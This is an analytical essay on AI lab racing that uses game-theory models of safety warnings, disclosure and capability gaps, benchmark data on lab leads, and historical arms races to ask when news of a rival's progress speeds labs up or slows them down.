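Customers can also learn a lot from an AI product. United Nations University contrasts AI with carmaking, where driving a car reveals little about how to manufacture it. Competitors can query a language model as often as they like and train their own models on its answers, a technique called distillation. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* describes a cycle in which one lab pulls ahead, the others work out what it did, and the gap closes. It finds that open models have caught up with each new generation in half the time they took for the one before.

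Other recent evidence suggests that no lab keeps a capability to itself for long. Open-weight models have recently lagged closed ones by four months, which Epoch AI says is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI also finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and never by less than four. In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, Redwood Research infers from the small gap between open and closed models that AI companies don't have much "secret sauce".

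At the frontier, leads can be even shorter. Google's Gemini 3 Pro set a record on Epoch AI's index of capabilities in November 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro beat it 23 days later. OpenAI may have hurried its release, but it must have done most of the work before Google's launch. Fast Company Middle East reported that the Chinese company Z.ai released its GLM-5 model within a week of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, with no suggestion that it had borrowed from Opus. A release soon after a rival's is therefore poor evidence that the rival's launch caused anyone to speed up.

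But most of these figures measure how quickly labs match a model after its release, which doesn't show that rivals knew about it beforehand. Fast copying could even mean that competitors learn a great deal from a release, starting with the fact that such a model is possible. Labs also keep some secrets that they think are valuable, such as the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment.

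Publishing what every lab has already heard can still matter, but it should matter less when labs have good private information. In the earlier worked example, where the noise in each lab's private information had a standard deviation of 0.5, an impressive launch increased the share of labs racing from 50% to 94%. If staff moves and product testing had reduced that noise to 0.1, the same launch would increase the share to only about 64%. This assumes that the labs' errors are independent. A rumor that misleads all of them in the same way would have an effect more like that of public news.

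### What would settle it

A disclosure can tip labs into racing by changing what they expect of each other only if the labs are in a coordination game, which the threat of future punishment can create. The disclosure must also tell them something new, even if that is only that everyone else now knows what it says. News about danger or feasibility can also move labs out of the coordination game, but only if they are already close to leaving it or the news is dramatic.

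Executives' statements, like those at Davos, can't show which game the labs are in. The labs' behavior would be more informative. If a lab slowed down once it had good evidence that its main rivals had, even though it faced no penalty for carrying on, that would point to a coordination game. A lab that slowed down while its rivals were visibly racing would presumably think restraint is best whatever the others do. Internal records would also help, particularly if a lab had written down in advance what it would do in each case.

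One could test whether rivals learned anything from a disclosure by comparing their expectations just before and just after it. The ideal evidence would be a lab's internal forecasts of a competitor's next model, especially if they also included what the lab thought other labs expected. If those forecasts barely changed, the disclosure could hardly have caused a race. If they changed a lot, one would then check whether the lab cut its safety testing or brought forward a training run.

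## The case that the effect depends on who speaks and through which channel

Because rivals know that labs usually choose what to disclose, they can learn from a lab's decision to speak as well as from the facts it reveals. A lab may announce a lead to discourage competitors, or keep quiet about its tests because it has something to protect. On this view, the same fact can lead rivals to speed up, slow down or do nothing, depending on which lab revealed it, what that lab stood to gain and who else heard.

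Economists have made "it depends" more definite by working out which firms would speak, what their rivals would infer, and when that would make the rivals work harder. Some evidence also suggests that competition affects what real firms disclose. Kao (2025) found that the approval of a competitor's drug made pharmaceutical companies 13% less likely to report the results of their own clinical trials.

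### A true warning with two audiences

Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, studies a lab that has found real evidence of danger, such as a model's ability to discover flaws in widely used software. If the lab publishes the evidence, defenders can fix the flaws. But advanced projects find dangerous capabilities more often than others, so the warning is also a sign that the lab is ahead. Ding's opening example is Anthropic's April 2026 announcement of an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview.

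In the model, lab A privately learns whether it has found a danger, whether its research has reached an important milestone, and how much it would cost to prepare a warning. Lab A then warns or stays silent. Its rival, lab B, sees this choice and decides whether to keep its planned pace or speed up ("pursuit"). Lab A can't fake evidence of a danger, and its warning contains nothing else about its progress.

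In Ding's numerical example, 20% of evaluations find a danger. A lab that finds one has a 70% chance of being advanced, compared with 10% for a lab that doesn't. If B speeds up, it gains 10 if A is advanced, because B might still catch up in a valuable market, and 0 if A isn't. Speeding up costs B 3, plus another 3 if the danger is real, since rushing is then riskier. After a warning, B's expected gain from pursuit is therefore

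10m − 6,

where m is the probability that A is advanced. B pursues if m is above 60% and is indifferent at exactly 60%. With no news at all, B expects to lose 1.4 by speeding up, so it keeps to its plan.

Confirming the danger makes B more cautious, so B pursues only if what the warning suggests about A's progress outweighs that caution. In this example, a small change can alter the result. If a confirmed danger raised B's cost by 4 instead of 3, B would have to be more than 70% sure that A was advanced to pursue, and warnings would never trigger pursuit.

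### Why advanced labs are quieter

If lab A warns, it gets a private return b, which includes its own benefit from a safer world and any outside reward. Preparing the warning reduces its payoff by an amount equally likely to be anything from 0 to 12. When B pursues, A loses 3 if it is advanced and 1 if it isn't, because an advanced lab has a more valuable lead to lose. So if x is the probability that B pursues after a warning, an advanced lab warns when this reduction is below b − 3x, and any other lab warns when it is below b − x.

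When b is 4, B can't ignore every warning in equilibrium. If it did, a third of advanced labs and a third of the others would warn, so a warning would mean a 70% chance that A was advanced, and B would want to pursue. B can't pursue after every warning either. If it did, only 8% of advanced labs would warn, compared with 25% of the others, so a warning would mean a 44% chance that A was advanced, which is too low for B to want to pursue.

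In equilibrium, B pursues 60.6% of the time. Of the labs that have found a danger, 18.2% of the advanced ones and 28.3% of the others then warn, which makes m exactly 60% and leaves B indifferent about pursuing. Given the same evidence, a lab whose warning would cost 3 speaks if it isn't advanced and stays silent if it is. B fully believes the evidence but discounts what it implies about A's progress, because B knows that advanced labs are more likely to stay silent.

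Real companies presumably don't choose research plans at random. Ding also considers a version in which rivals have different costs of speeding up, and each makes a definite choice that A can't predict. Most of the results still hold. In either version, an outsider might see pursuit after one warning but not after a very similar one.

### Subsidies and accident risk

Labs that stay silent withhold evidence that defenders need. In Ding's model, a subsidy for warnings brings out more of them, but it also makes each one more likely to trigger pursuit.

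Suppose a subsidy raises A's private return from 4 to 5 and B's behavior doesn't change at first. Warnings from advanced labs increase by 46%, but those from other labs by only 29%, because fewer advanced labs were warning to begin with. A warning now means a 63% chance that A is advanced, so B wants to pursue every time. That would push many advanced labs back into silence. The two sides are in balance again when B pursues 76% of the time, at which point m is back to 60%. Someone who checked only whether warnings were accurate and how advanced their senders were would notice no change, although pursuit had become more common. (If rivals have different costs, m rises slightly.)

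To see what this does to safety, Ding assumes that both labs would suffer from the same accident. A warning lowers the probability of that accident by 3 percentage points because defenders act on it, and pursuit raises it by 4. Warnings therefore reduce risk on balance if they trigger pursuit less than 75% of the time. Without a subsidy, A's private return is 0.75, which comes entirely from the lower chance of an accident. The model's formulas then give these results:

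| Subsidy | Advanced labs that warn | Other labs that warn | Pursuit after a warning | Change in accident probability (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.4% | 5.3% | 11.4% | −0.020 |
| 1.725 | 11.3% | 17.5% | 37.5% | −0.039 |
| 3.25 | 18.2% | 28.3% | 60.6% | −0.024 |
| 4.2 | 22.5% | 35.0% | 75.0% | 0 |
| 6.25 | 33.3% | 50.0% | 100% | +0.077 |

The percentages of labs that warn are shares of only the labs that have found a danger. All the changes in risk are small compared with the initial accident probability of 3.6%, partly because most dangers stay secret.

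In this model, unsubsidized warnings always lower the risk of an accident, as the first row illustrates. A lab with no outside reward uses resources to prepare its warning and is harmed by any pursuit, and its only benefit is a lower chance of an accident. It would warn only if the defenders' work outweighed the danger from pursuit, so we can infer from its decision to warn that the warning makes an accident less likely.

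A lab that is rewarded for warning might warn even when the net effect on safety is bad. A modest subsidy still helps in the example, because A ignores the harm an accident would do to others and so warns too rarely. The best subsidy is 1.725, and anything above 4.2 makes warnings worse than no warnings. If A itself stood to lose about 140 from an accident instead of 25, the best subsidy would be zero.

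Ding counts publicity and legal protection as outside rewards too. A warning that impresses investors or customers therefore counts as subsidized, even if nobody pays the lab to issue it. The reassuring result about unsubsidized warnings may not apply to many warnings from commercial labs.

When A's return is small and there is no subsidy, another possible equilibrium is that no lab ever warns, because each expects B to treat any warning as proof of a lead. Ding argues that this equilibrium is fragile, since labs that aren't advanced have the most reason to warn and B should realize this. But B would have to work this out by reasoning alone, because it has never seen a warning in that equilibrium.

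### What a confidential channel changes

Suppose A can also report a danger to defenders without B finding out. The confidential channel reaches fewer defenders, so a confidential report lowers the probability of an accident by 2 percentage points instead of 3. With a subsidy of 3.25 for either kind of report, a confidential report is worth 3.75 to A and a public one is worth 4.

An advanced lab gains an extra 0.25 by warning publicly but loses 3 if B pursues, so it would leave the public channel if B pursued after more than one in twelve public warnings. B would then know that public warnings came only from labs that weren't advanced, and would stop pursuing. If B pursued less often than one in twelve, every advanced lab that reported would do so publicly, and B would want to pursue after every warning. The probability of pursuit therefore settles at one in twelve, or 8.3%, down from 60.6%.

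At that rate, nearly a third of advanced labs with evidence report it, and about a third of those use the confidential channel. The others all report publicly. The probability that the sender of a public warning is advanced is still 60%, but the reduction in accident probability grows from 0.024 to 0.159 percentage points.

Most of this improvement comes from public warnings, which are now more common and rarely trigger pursuit. They account for about 0.131 points of the reduction, and the confidential reports themselves account for only about 0.029. The confidential channel helps mainly because advanced labs could use it if B pursued more often. Larger subsidies also become safer, because if both channels get the same subsidy, the difference between them stays at 0.25 and the rate of pursuit doesn't rise.

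These numbers also allow an equilibrium in which labs use only the confidential channel, because B would treat any public warning as a sign of a lead. The accident probability then falls by 0.125 points, which is still much better than with public warnings alone.

Publicity matters even more if A has to report every danger it finds. Labs can then no longer select which dangers to reveal, so a public report means a 70% chance that A is advanced, and B always pursues. The accident probability would rise by 0.2 points. If the reports were confidential and reached all the defenders but not B, it would fall by 0.6 points.

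This apparently strong argument for confidentiality depends on Ding's assumption that B keeps to its planned pace unless it hears something alarming. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing, a confidential channel that hid a lab's progress could make secret sprints easier. Keeping evidence of specific dangers confidential while making each lab's overall pace visible might resolve the conflict, although the two may be hard to separate.

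### When news of a lead discourages rivals

In Ding's model, lab B gains more from speeding up when lab A is advanced, because B can still catch up. If A's lead were secure, B would gain less from speeding up when A was advanced. News of A's progress would then discourage B, and advanced labs would have the most reason to disclose their progress. Whether a disclosure spurs or discourages a rival therefore depends on whether extra effort is worth more or less to the rival when the sender is ahead.

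In the model in *Revealing Private Information in a Patent Race* (Kocourek, 2021), a rival's breakthrough can make a firm slow down or speed up. Two firms each need two breakthroughs to win a patent, and each can prove that it has made the first without revealing how. Suppose research difficulty is 0.1 on Kocourek's scale, which rises with the cost of research and the firms' impatience and falls with the value of the patent. If the firms can see each other's progress, the model's equations imply that a firm without a breakthrough cuts its effort by about 29% when its rival makes one. A firm that already has a breakthrough raises its effort by about 48%, because its rival has caught up.

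If progress is private, a firm that has just made its first breakthrough has to guess how far its rival has got. Revealing the breakthrough discourages a rival that is behind but spurs on one that is level or soon will be. It also gives the rival an information advantage, because the rival now knows where the firm stands and will keep its own success secret. In this model, a firm never reveals its breakthrough after its rival has done so.

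Firms reveal immediately if the difficulty is above about 0.171, because a rival that is behind will probably stay behind for a long time. Below about 0.111, they never reveal. In between, they sometimes reveal and sometimes wait, hoping the other firm will reveal first.

A larger prize lowers the difficulty on this scale and so favors secrecy. *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races* (Kim and Poggi, 2025) also finds that very large rewards for winning can discourage firms from disclosing intermediate advances. If AI labs expect an enormous prize, they should seldom try to scare off competitors by announcing progress. Yet they announce progress often, so they are probably addressing someone else, such as customers or investors, whom Kocourek leaves out.

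A breakthrough can also show rivals that the technology works. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016) describes an earlier model by Choi in which one firm's early success always helps its opponent by signaling that the research is easier than it might have been. Ding cites a 2026 paper by Shao, Wu and Zhang in which a milestone reveals both that a project is feasible and that its owner is further ahead. News of feasibility encourages rivals but the wider lead discourages them, so firms disclose when the discouragement is stronger. Timing could matter too. In *Strategic R and D success announcements* (1995), where feasibility is also uncertain, firms announce successes that come early enough in the race and suppress later ones.

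When one competitor is clearly stronger, deterrence can lead to complete openness. *Voluntary Disclosure in Asymmetric Contests* (2024) finds that the strongest type of favorite reveals its strength to discourage the underdog, while the weakest type of underdog reveals its weakness so that the favorite will relax. In the only equilibrium, the competitors reveal all their private information. Ding's advanced labs instead hide their strength, because they could lose by provoking a rival that can still catch them.

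Some of the best evidence that the speaker matters comes from drug development. Zhang (2024), in *Corporate R&D Investments Following Competitors' Voluntary Disclosures*, found that companies invested less after a strong rival disclosed that it had started an early-phase clinical trial in the same therapeutic area, and more after a weak rival did. This is possibly because a weak rival's trial suggests that an area is promising without making it much harder to win. If AI labs respond the same way, a breakthrough announced by a struggling start-up might lead rivals to invest more than the same breakthrough announced by Google DeepMind. But patents and years of trials protect a lead in medicine better than anything currently protects a lead in AI, so strong labs may be less able to deter rivals than strong drug companies are.

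### When rivals have to agree on what a signal means

When a developer has several rivals, each rival must consider how the others will interpret a disclosure. *Signaling in a Global Game* (Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan, 2006) studies this problem through a model of a central bank defending its currency against many speculators. The bank knows how strong its position is, and each speculator has a noisy private signal about it. Before the speculators decide whether to attack, the bank can take a costly public step that makes an attack more expensive, such as raising interest rates.

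Suppose many AI labs are holding back from racing, and a government or a leading lab wants to defend this arrangement. The defender knows the arrangement's strength, which is the largest share of labs that can race without it collapsing. At a strength of 0.4, it survives if no more than 40% of labs race. The defender values a stronger arrangement more, and could delay a valuable release to show its commitment. Suppose also that a racing lab gains as much if the arrangement collapses as it loses if the arrangement survives.

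If the defender can do nothing, there is a single equilibrium, in which the arrangement collapses whenever its strength is below 0.5. Labs can learn about the arrangement's strength from seeing the defender take a burdensome step to protect it, so allowing such a step does not simply lower this threshold. A defender wouldn't take the step if the arrangement were too weak to be worth saving, or so strong that few labs would race anyway. Labs that see the step can therefore infer that the arrangement's strength is somewhere in the middle.

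Labs can respond to the defender's step in more than one way. If they all ignore it, the defender has no reason to take it, and the arrangement still collapses when its strength is below 0.5. If they all treat it as a cue to hold back, the defender has a reason to take it. Suppose the step lowers the defender's payoff by 0.3 and the noise in the labs' signals has a standard deviation of 0.1. The paper's formulas then imply that the defender takes the step when the arrangement's strength is between 0.30 and about 0.41, and that the arrangement collapses only below 0.30. Steps of other sizes can support further equilibria.

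Angeletos and colleagues call this a policy trap, because the defender's best move depends on what everyone already expects it to mean. The same delay could reassure labs in one equilibrium and achieve nothing in another. Making the step less public doesn't necessarily help, since several equilibria can survive even when each player sees the step with a small, separate error. The trap can also arise when the step doesn't change the players' payoffs, as long as it lowers the defender's.

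Unlike the sunspots discussed earlier, the informed party's choice carries information, and this restores the multiple equilibria that private signals had eliminated. The multiple equilibria also depend on coordination among many small speculators. If the bank faced one large speculator instead, a single outcome would remain as the noise vanished.

The result limits how much we can predict from the speaker and the channel alone. Two labs could use the same channel to make commitments that demand equal sacrifice, yet get different responses because their rivals had learned to interpret those commitments differently. It might therefore be worth establishing a convention about what a delay means before anyone needs it.

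### Where Ding's assumptions may fail

Ding's model has one sender and one rival. With several rivals, if one gave chase, the others could speed up too, which would raise an advanced lab's losses and give it more reason to stay silent. More than one lab might also find the same danger. Each could then wait for another to give the warning and bear the losses, or an advanced lab might decide to speak because the news was about to come out anyway. The model excludes both possibilities, and it isn't clear which would be stronger.

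It also assumes that warnings reveal nothing directly about capabilities, although Ding notes that Anthropic's April announcement included benchmark results. Suppose a warning showed exactly how advanced its sender was, with the private return still at 4. B would always pursue advanced labs and never the others. The share of advanced labs that warned would fall from 18.2% to 8.3%, but more of the others would warn, and the accident probability would fall by 0.048 points instead of 0.024. So warnings that reveal capabilities aren't necessarily worse for safety. However, the calculation treats all dangers as equally serious. Losing the advanced labs' warnings would matter more if those labs found the most serious dangers.

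Rivals may not believe a real warning as readily as B does. Outsiders can check a flaw in published software, but they can't easily check a claim about how an unreleased model behaves. A lab that isn't advanced might therefore issue exaggerated warnings to impress investors. Rivals would then learn less from warnings about the danger and the lab's progress, and defenders might start to ignore them.

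Finally, B's willingness to pursue depends on whether it can still catch up. Recent leads in AI have been short, so for now pursuit is more plausible than deterrence. That could change if a lab's models sped up its own research so much that nobody could catch it, but rivals might not agree on when that had happened. A lab that announced such a lead might persuade one competitor to give up and another to sprint before it was too late.

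## How close the rivals are and how much a small lead is worth

The four positions differ first on how a lab reacts when it learns a rival's actual progress. The lab could feel less pressure to race if the gap is too wide for cutting corners to matter, or more pressure if the gap is small enough to close.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which teams trade safety for speed. Each team has a capability x, equally likely to be anything from 0 to μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Its score is x − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI works, 1 − η if another team's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. The parameter η, called enmity, is how much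 worse a team considers a rival's success than its own. At η = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a team's score, so μ shows how much skill matters compared with recklessness. With two teams, the model's formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Enmity (η) | Range of capability (μ) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows both |
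|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.9 | 1.44 | 20% | 49% | 49% |
| 0.9 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 21% |

The teams are always safest when none of them knows any team's capabilities, including its own. Once they know their own, learning each other's makes them safer in the first row, makes no difference in the next two and makes them less safe in the last.

A team that knows only its own capability takes big risks only if it is weak, and a weak team wins only if its rival is weak too. When both capabilities are public, even two strong teams take big risks if they are close in capability. If capabilities vary widely, as they do when μ is 4, closely matched pairs are more common than pairs of weak teams, so public knowledge is more dangerous.

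Adding teams also matters. With five teams instead of two, the risks in the third row rise to 68%, 74% and 73%.

### When the better lab might lose

In that model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, drop this assumption and otherwise keep the same payoffs for two players. If k is a player's capability minus its safety, player i beats player j with probability

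1 / (1 + exp(−m(k_i − k_j))).

The parameter m, called decisiveness, determines how much a lead in performance improves the chance of winning. At m = 0, the two rivals have equal chances of winning whatever their performance. A lead of 0.1 in performance gives a 55% chance of winning at m = 2, 65% at m = 6 and 88% at m = 20. As m grows without limit, the better performer is certain to win, as in the older model.

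Suppose both players know the capability gap between them, Δ. In the limiting case, the leader's safety is min(1, Δ/η), and the laggard's is (1 − η) times that. If η is 0.9, the leader's safety is 0.10 with a gap of 0.09 and 0.50 with a gap of 0.45.

The leader is as careful as it can be without tempting the laggard to overtake it. With a gap of 0.45, the laggard could draw level only by cutting its own safety to 0.05, so winning that way would be worth 0.05 to the laggard. Letting the leader win is worth the same amount, 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.05.

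When m is finite, two equally capable labs each choose a safety level s of 2/(ηm), capped at 1. A lab that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by mε/4, and winning instead of losing is worth ηs to it. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the half of cases where the lab would have won anyway. These two effects balance at s = 2/(ηm). If η is 0.9, equally capable labs take full precautions as long as m is below about 2.2.

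Solving the model's equations for η = 0.9 gives:

| Gap (Δ) | Safety when the better performer always wins (leader, laggard) | Risk of disaster | Safety at m = 6 (leader, laggard) | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0 | 100% | 0.37, 0.37 | 63% |
| 0.09 | 0.10, 0.01 | 90% | 0.40, 0.34 | 62% |
| 0.45 | 0.50, 0.05 | 50% | 0.60, 0.30 | 49% |
| 0.90 | 1.00, 0.10 | 0% | 0.95, 0.30 | 17% |

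When the outcome of the race depends partly on luck, closely matched labs are much safer, because a small lead is no longer worth a large risk. Luck also makes widely separated labs less safe, because a careless lab that is far behind sometimes wins.

### Two effects of knowing a rival's position

Emery-Xu and colleagues find that labs compete less when public information shows they are far apart, and cut corners when it shows they are close. The paper illustrates both effects with Cold War arms and space programs.

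At high enmity, a wide gap calms the race mainly because the leader takes more care once it no longer fears being caught. People often attribute the calming effect to the laggard giving up, but at m = 6 the laggard is no safer when it is 0.90 behind than when it is level. The laggard becomes noticeably safer only when enmity is lower. For example, with η at 0.5, a gap of 0.45 and the better performer certain to win, the leader's safety is 0.90 and the laggard's is 0.45.

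Decisiveness determines which effect is stronger. When both capabilities are public, two equal labs raise their safety from 0 to 0.37 as m falls from infinity to 6. Labs that know only their own capability respond more slowly, because the danger then comes from weak labs that suspect they are behind and still have little to lose. So as races become less decisive, public information soon becomes safer than private information. In a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager write that revealing capabilities is better than hiding them unless the race is highly decisive. They add that leading AI labs had regularly published their results while still investing in safety, which the older model wouldn't predict.

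The paper reports that public information becomes the riskier of the two at about m = 6, where both risks are a little over 40%. That figure comes from a simulation with η = 0.9 and μ = 1.44, the third row of the first table, in which the two risks become equal again as m grows without limit. But 6 is not a general threshold, because with a different μ the curves would cross somewhere else or perhaps not at all. (The paper also prints a condition for public information to be riskier in the limiting case. At η = 0.9 it requires μ to be above 2.84, but Armstrong and colleagues' formulas put the boundary at 1.44.)

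### Why ignorance is safest

Labs in the model do best when they don't know any lab's capability, including their own. With the same values and the better performer certain to win, such labs all choose a safety level of 0.80. If each lab learns its own capability, x, it chooses a safety level of x/1.9. That is 0.19 for a lab with a capability of 0.36 and 0.76 for the strongest possible lab, so even the strongest lab takes less care than if it didn't know its capability.

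Labs that know they are weak cut corners because they have little chance of winning otherwise. This brings their performance closer to that of the strong labs, so any lab can overtake more potential rivals with a small cut in safety and is more tempted to make one. A lab that doesn't know whether it is weak or strong has a 50% chance of winning and doesn't want to ruin that chance by cutting corners.

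Armstrong and colleagues argued in 2013 that AI researchers didn't know how hard it would be to build AI or which approach would work. Companies that can predict how well their next model will do are much less ignorant, and they can't choose to forget what they know. For them, the practical comparison is between private and public knowledge of capabilities.

The model also assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues relax this assumption and find that the race gets more dangerous, because each lab bears less of the consequences of its own carelessness. If the winner and the loser contribute equally to overall safety, the risk for ignorant labs in the example rises from 20% to 56%. This version seems closer to AI, where every leading lab trains and runs its own powerful models.

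Enmity between rivals also matters, and it is probably lower between two American companies than between the United States and China. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models states that can deploy a technology before making it safe. In that model, a laggard that is only moderately hostile or not very capable waits until it has caught up before using the technology. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite related work by Stafford and others in which a wider gap lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high. News of a large lead may therefore reassure a commercial competitor but alarm a hostile government.

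Unlike the coordination games discussed earlier, this model has only one equilibrium in each information setting, so disclosure can't tip labs from one equilibrium to another. It can still change how much care they take, but publicity has no effect beyond the facts it conveys.

### Where the leading labs stood at the end of 2026

The two leading labs' public models were almost equally capable. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a capability index. ProPakistani reported that in June Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took first place on it, one point ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro. By late November the two companies' best public models were tied at about 174, according to *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard* (Parekh, 2026). The top score had risen by about 13 points since June, so at that rate a one-point lead amounted to less than two weeks of progress.

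Other developers were further back. Google had led the index in November 2025, but TechCentral's *Inside Google's frantic push to close the AI gap* (2026) described it as playing catch-up by August. On December 3, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the proprietary frontier and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have at times trailed American ones by as much as 14 months since 2023. In Armstrong and colleagues' model with public capabilities, however, the leader's safety depends only on its gap to the second-placed team, so the tie at the top would matter more than how far behind the others are.

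Leads have also been short. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023, but the next-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted only a little over three months. The Decoder reported that first place had changed hands 17 times since February 2024 and that a model typically kept it for about seven weeks. Claude Fable 5 was the first Anthropic model to lead since Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out in June 2024. Anthropic regained the lead after more than a year without it, so the race hasn't been very decisive so far, at least if first place on an index is a fair proxy for winning.

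These scores cover only released models, and the labs have stronger ones. Parekh relayed an Axios report that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer thought it safe to release their companies' most capable internal models. In November OpenAI gave a rare look at its position by publishing its pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before it gets any further training. GPT-6.2 Astra, its best public model, scored about 0.76, and an unreleased model did better, at about 0.73. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that this "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's curve in response on December 4, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

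Neither lab can tell from the two curves who is ahead, though the curves are better evidence of each lab's own pace. As Mowshowitz explains, the scores depend on each lab's data and on how it breaks text into pieces, and they leave out everything a model learns after pretraining. OpenAI's loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, even though its models improved a great deal.

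Two labs that appear level could therefore be some distance apart. If the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues is right, proof that one lab had a clear internal lead would make the race safer, while proof that they were level internally would make it more dangerous. The usual worry about breakthroughs is the reverse. In Ding's model of safety warnings, a rival speeds up when it learns that the sender of the warning is ahead. The models disagree because Emery-Xu and colleagues hold each player's capability and budget fixed, so a player that is behind can respond only by cutting safety, whereas Ding's rival can put more effort into catching up. AI labs can do both, so I expect proof of a large lead to reduce the danger less than the table suggests.

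### Whether automated research makes small leads worth more

AI now does part of the work of building better AI, so a lab with slightly better models might use them to extend its lead. Suppose two labs follow the same path seven weeks apart. If the pace of research doubles for both, the follower is still seven weeks behind, but those weeks now contain as much progress as 14 weeks did before. The follower is then less likely to overtake through a lucky break, unless faster research makes those breaks bigger too, in which case the odds don't change.

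Secrecy could have the same effect. If the leading labs kept their best models for internal use, which some of their employees are now debating, followers would have less to copy and rivals would know less about each other's positions.

Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be high when researchers can see clearly how effort turns into success, as when a new technology is an iteration of an existing one. Steadily falling loss partly fits that description. But according to Parekh, Pachocki expects the next drop in loss to bring new abilities that nobody can name yet, so a lab can't be sure what it would gain from a given lead.

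Labs act on how decisive they believe the race is, and a disclosure can change that belief without changing the gap between them. With η at 0.9, two equal labs that believed m was 3 would choose a safety level of 0.74. If an announcement about self-improving AI convinced both that m was 10, they would choose 0.22. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that hype about rapid, certain progress could raise the risk in this way. They also suggest that a lab might cut corners merely because it thinks its rival believes the race is decisive.

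### The measurement that would settle it

The key quantity is how much a lead of a few weeks raises a lab's chance of finishing first, compared with how many weeks it could gain by skipping precautions. Suppose that dropping all its safety work would put a lab 12 weeks further ahead. A six-week lead is then worth 0.5 in the model's units, and the odds of winning with that lead reveal m:

| Chance that a lab six weeks ahead finishes first | Implied decisiveness (m) | Safety of two equal labs (η = 0.9) |
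|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.4 | 1.00 |
| 75% | 2.2 | 1.00 |
| 90% | 4.4 | 0.51 |
| 95% | 5.9 | 0.38 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 0.24 |

On these assumptions, the simulation's crossover near 6 corresponds to a race in which a six-week lead wins about 95% of the time. The rapid turnover at the top of Epoch AI's index suggests that the true win rate has been far lower, which favors openness. But that record covers public models, mostly from a period when AI did less of the research.

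It would be better for an outside evaluator to run the same tests on every leading lab's best internal model on the same day, and repeat them every few weeks. The results would show how often a lab with a given lead still had it six or 12 months later, and whether that became more common as AI took over more of the research. Public data can't show this. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that public benchmarks can't reveal how much AI is speeding up AI development, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's own assessment of that speedup relied substantially on non-public evidence. The labs would also have to disclose how much time their precautions take, because otherwise nobody can tell whether a six-week lead is large or small.

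## What followed when rivals learned of each other's progress

Labs don't publish records showing how they react to each other's news, so outsiders have to rely on episodes, from AI and from earlier arms races, in which one side learned something about the other and then acted. In each case it matters what the rival already knew, what it changed, and whether it would have done so anyway.

### Races fed by secrecy and bluff

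German chemists published the discovery of nuclear fission in early 1939, so physicists everywhere soon knew that a bomb might be possible. After that, each side could mostly only guess at the other's progress. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build one, and part of the evidence was that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had seized. By mid-1942 German officials had decided against an all-out bomb program, but the Americans didn't know this and were just starting theirs. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that this uncertainty is part of the reason why the US government put development ahead of safety. They also quote Einstein's later remark that he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that Germany would fail. (The paper has him writing this to Roosevelt, but it cites a Newsweek article from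 1947, two years after Roosevelt died.)

The Manhattan Project continued after the Allies learned that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. An Allied intelligence mission found papers showing this in Strasbourg in late 1944. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos around that time because the German threat had gone, but nearly everyone else stayed. The United States was still at war with Japan and had already spent heavily on the project. So fear of a German bomb explains the project's start much better than its continuation.

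A halt in publication can also reveal secret research. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British physicists had stopped publishing on fission, and he wrote to Stalin that this pointed to secret work on a weapon. Soviet spies had also reported such work, so it's hard to say how much the letter mattered.

The missile gap of the late 1950s began with a bluff by Nikita Khrushchev, who boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages. Some American estimates gave the Soviet Union hundreds of intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960 and sped up American missile programs soon after taking office. By September 1961, satellite photographs had led intelligence analysts to cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, and the true number was probably about four. The United States still deployed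 1,000 Minuteman missiles. False beliefs helped start this build-up, but the Air Force had wanted even more missiles, and any president would have found it hard to cancel them.

In October 1961 a US official corrected the record by announcing that America was far ahead, which exposed Khrushchev's bluff. A year later Soviet missiles were in Cuba. Historians disagree about how much Khrushchev wanted to close the real gap and how much to protect Cuba, but accurate news of a large American lead evidently didn't persuade him to give up.

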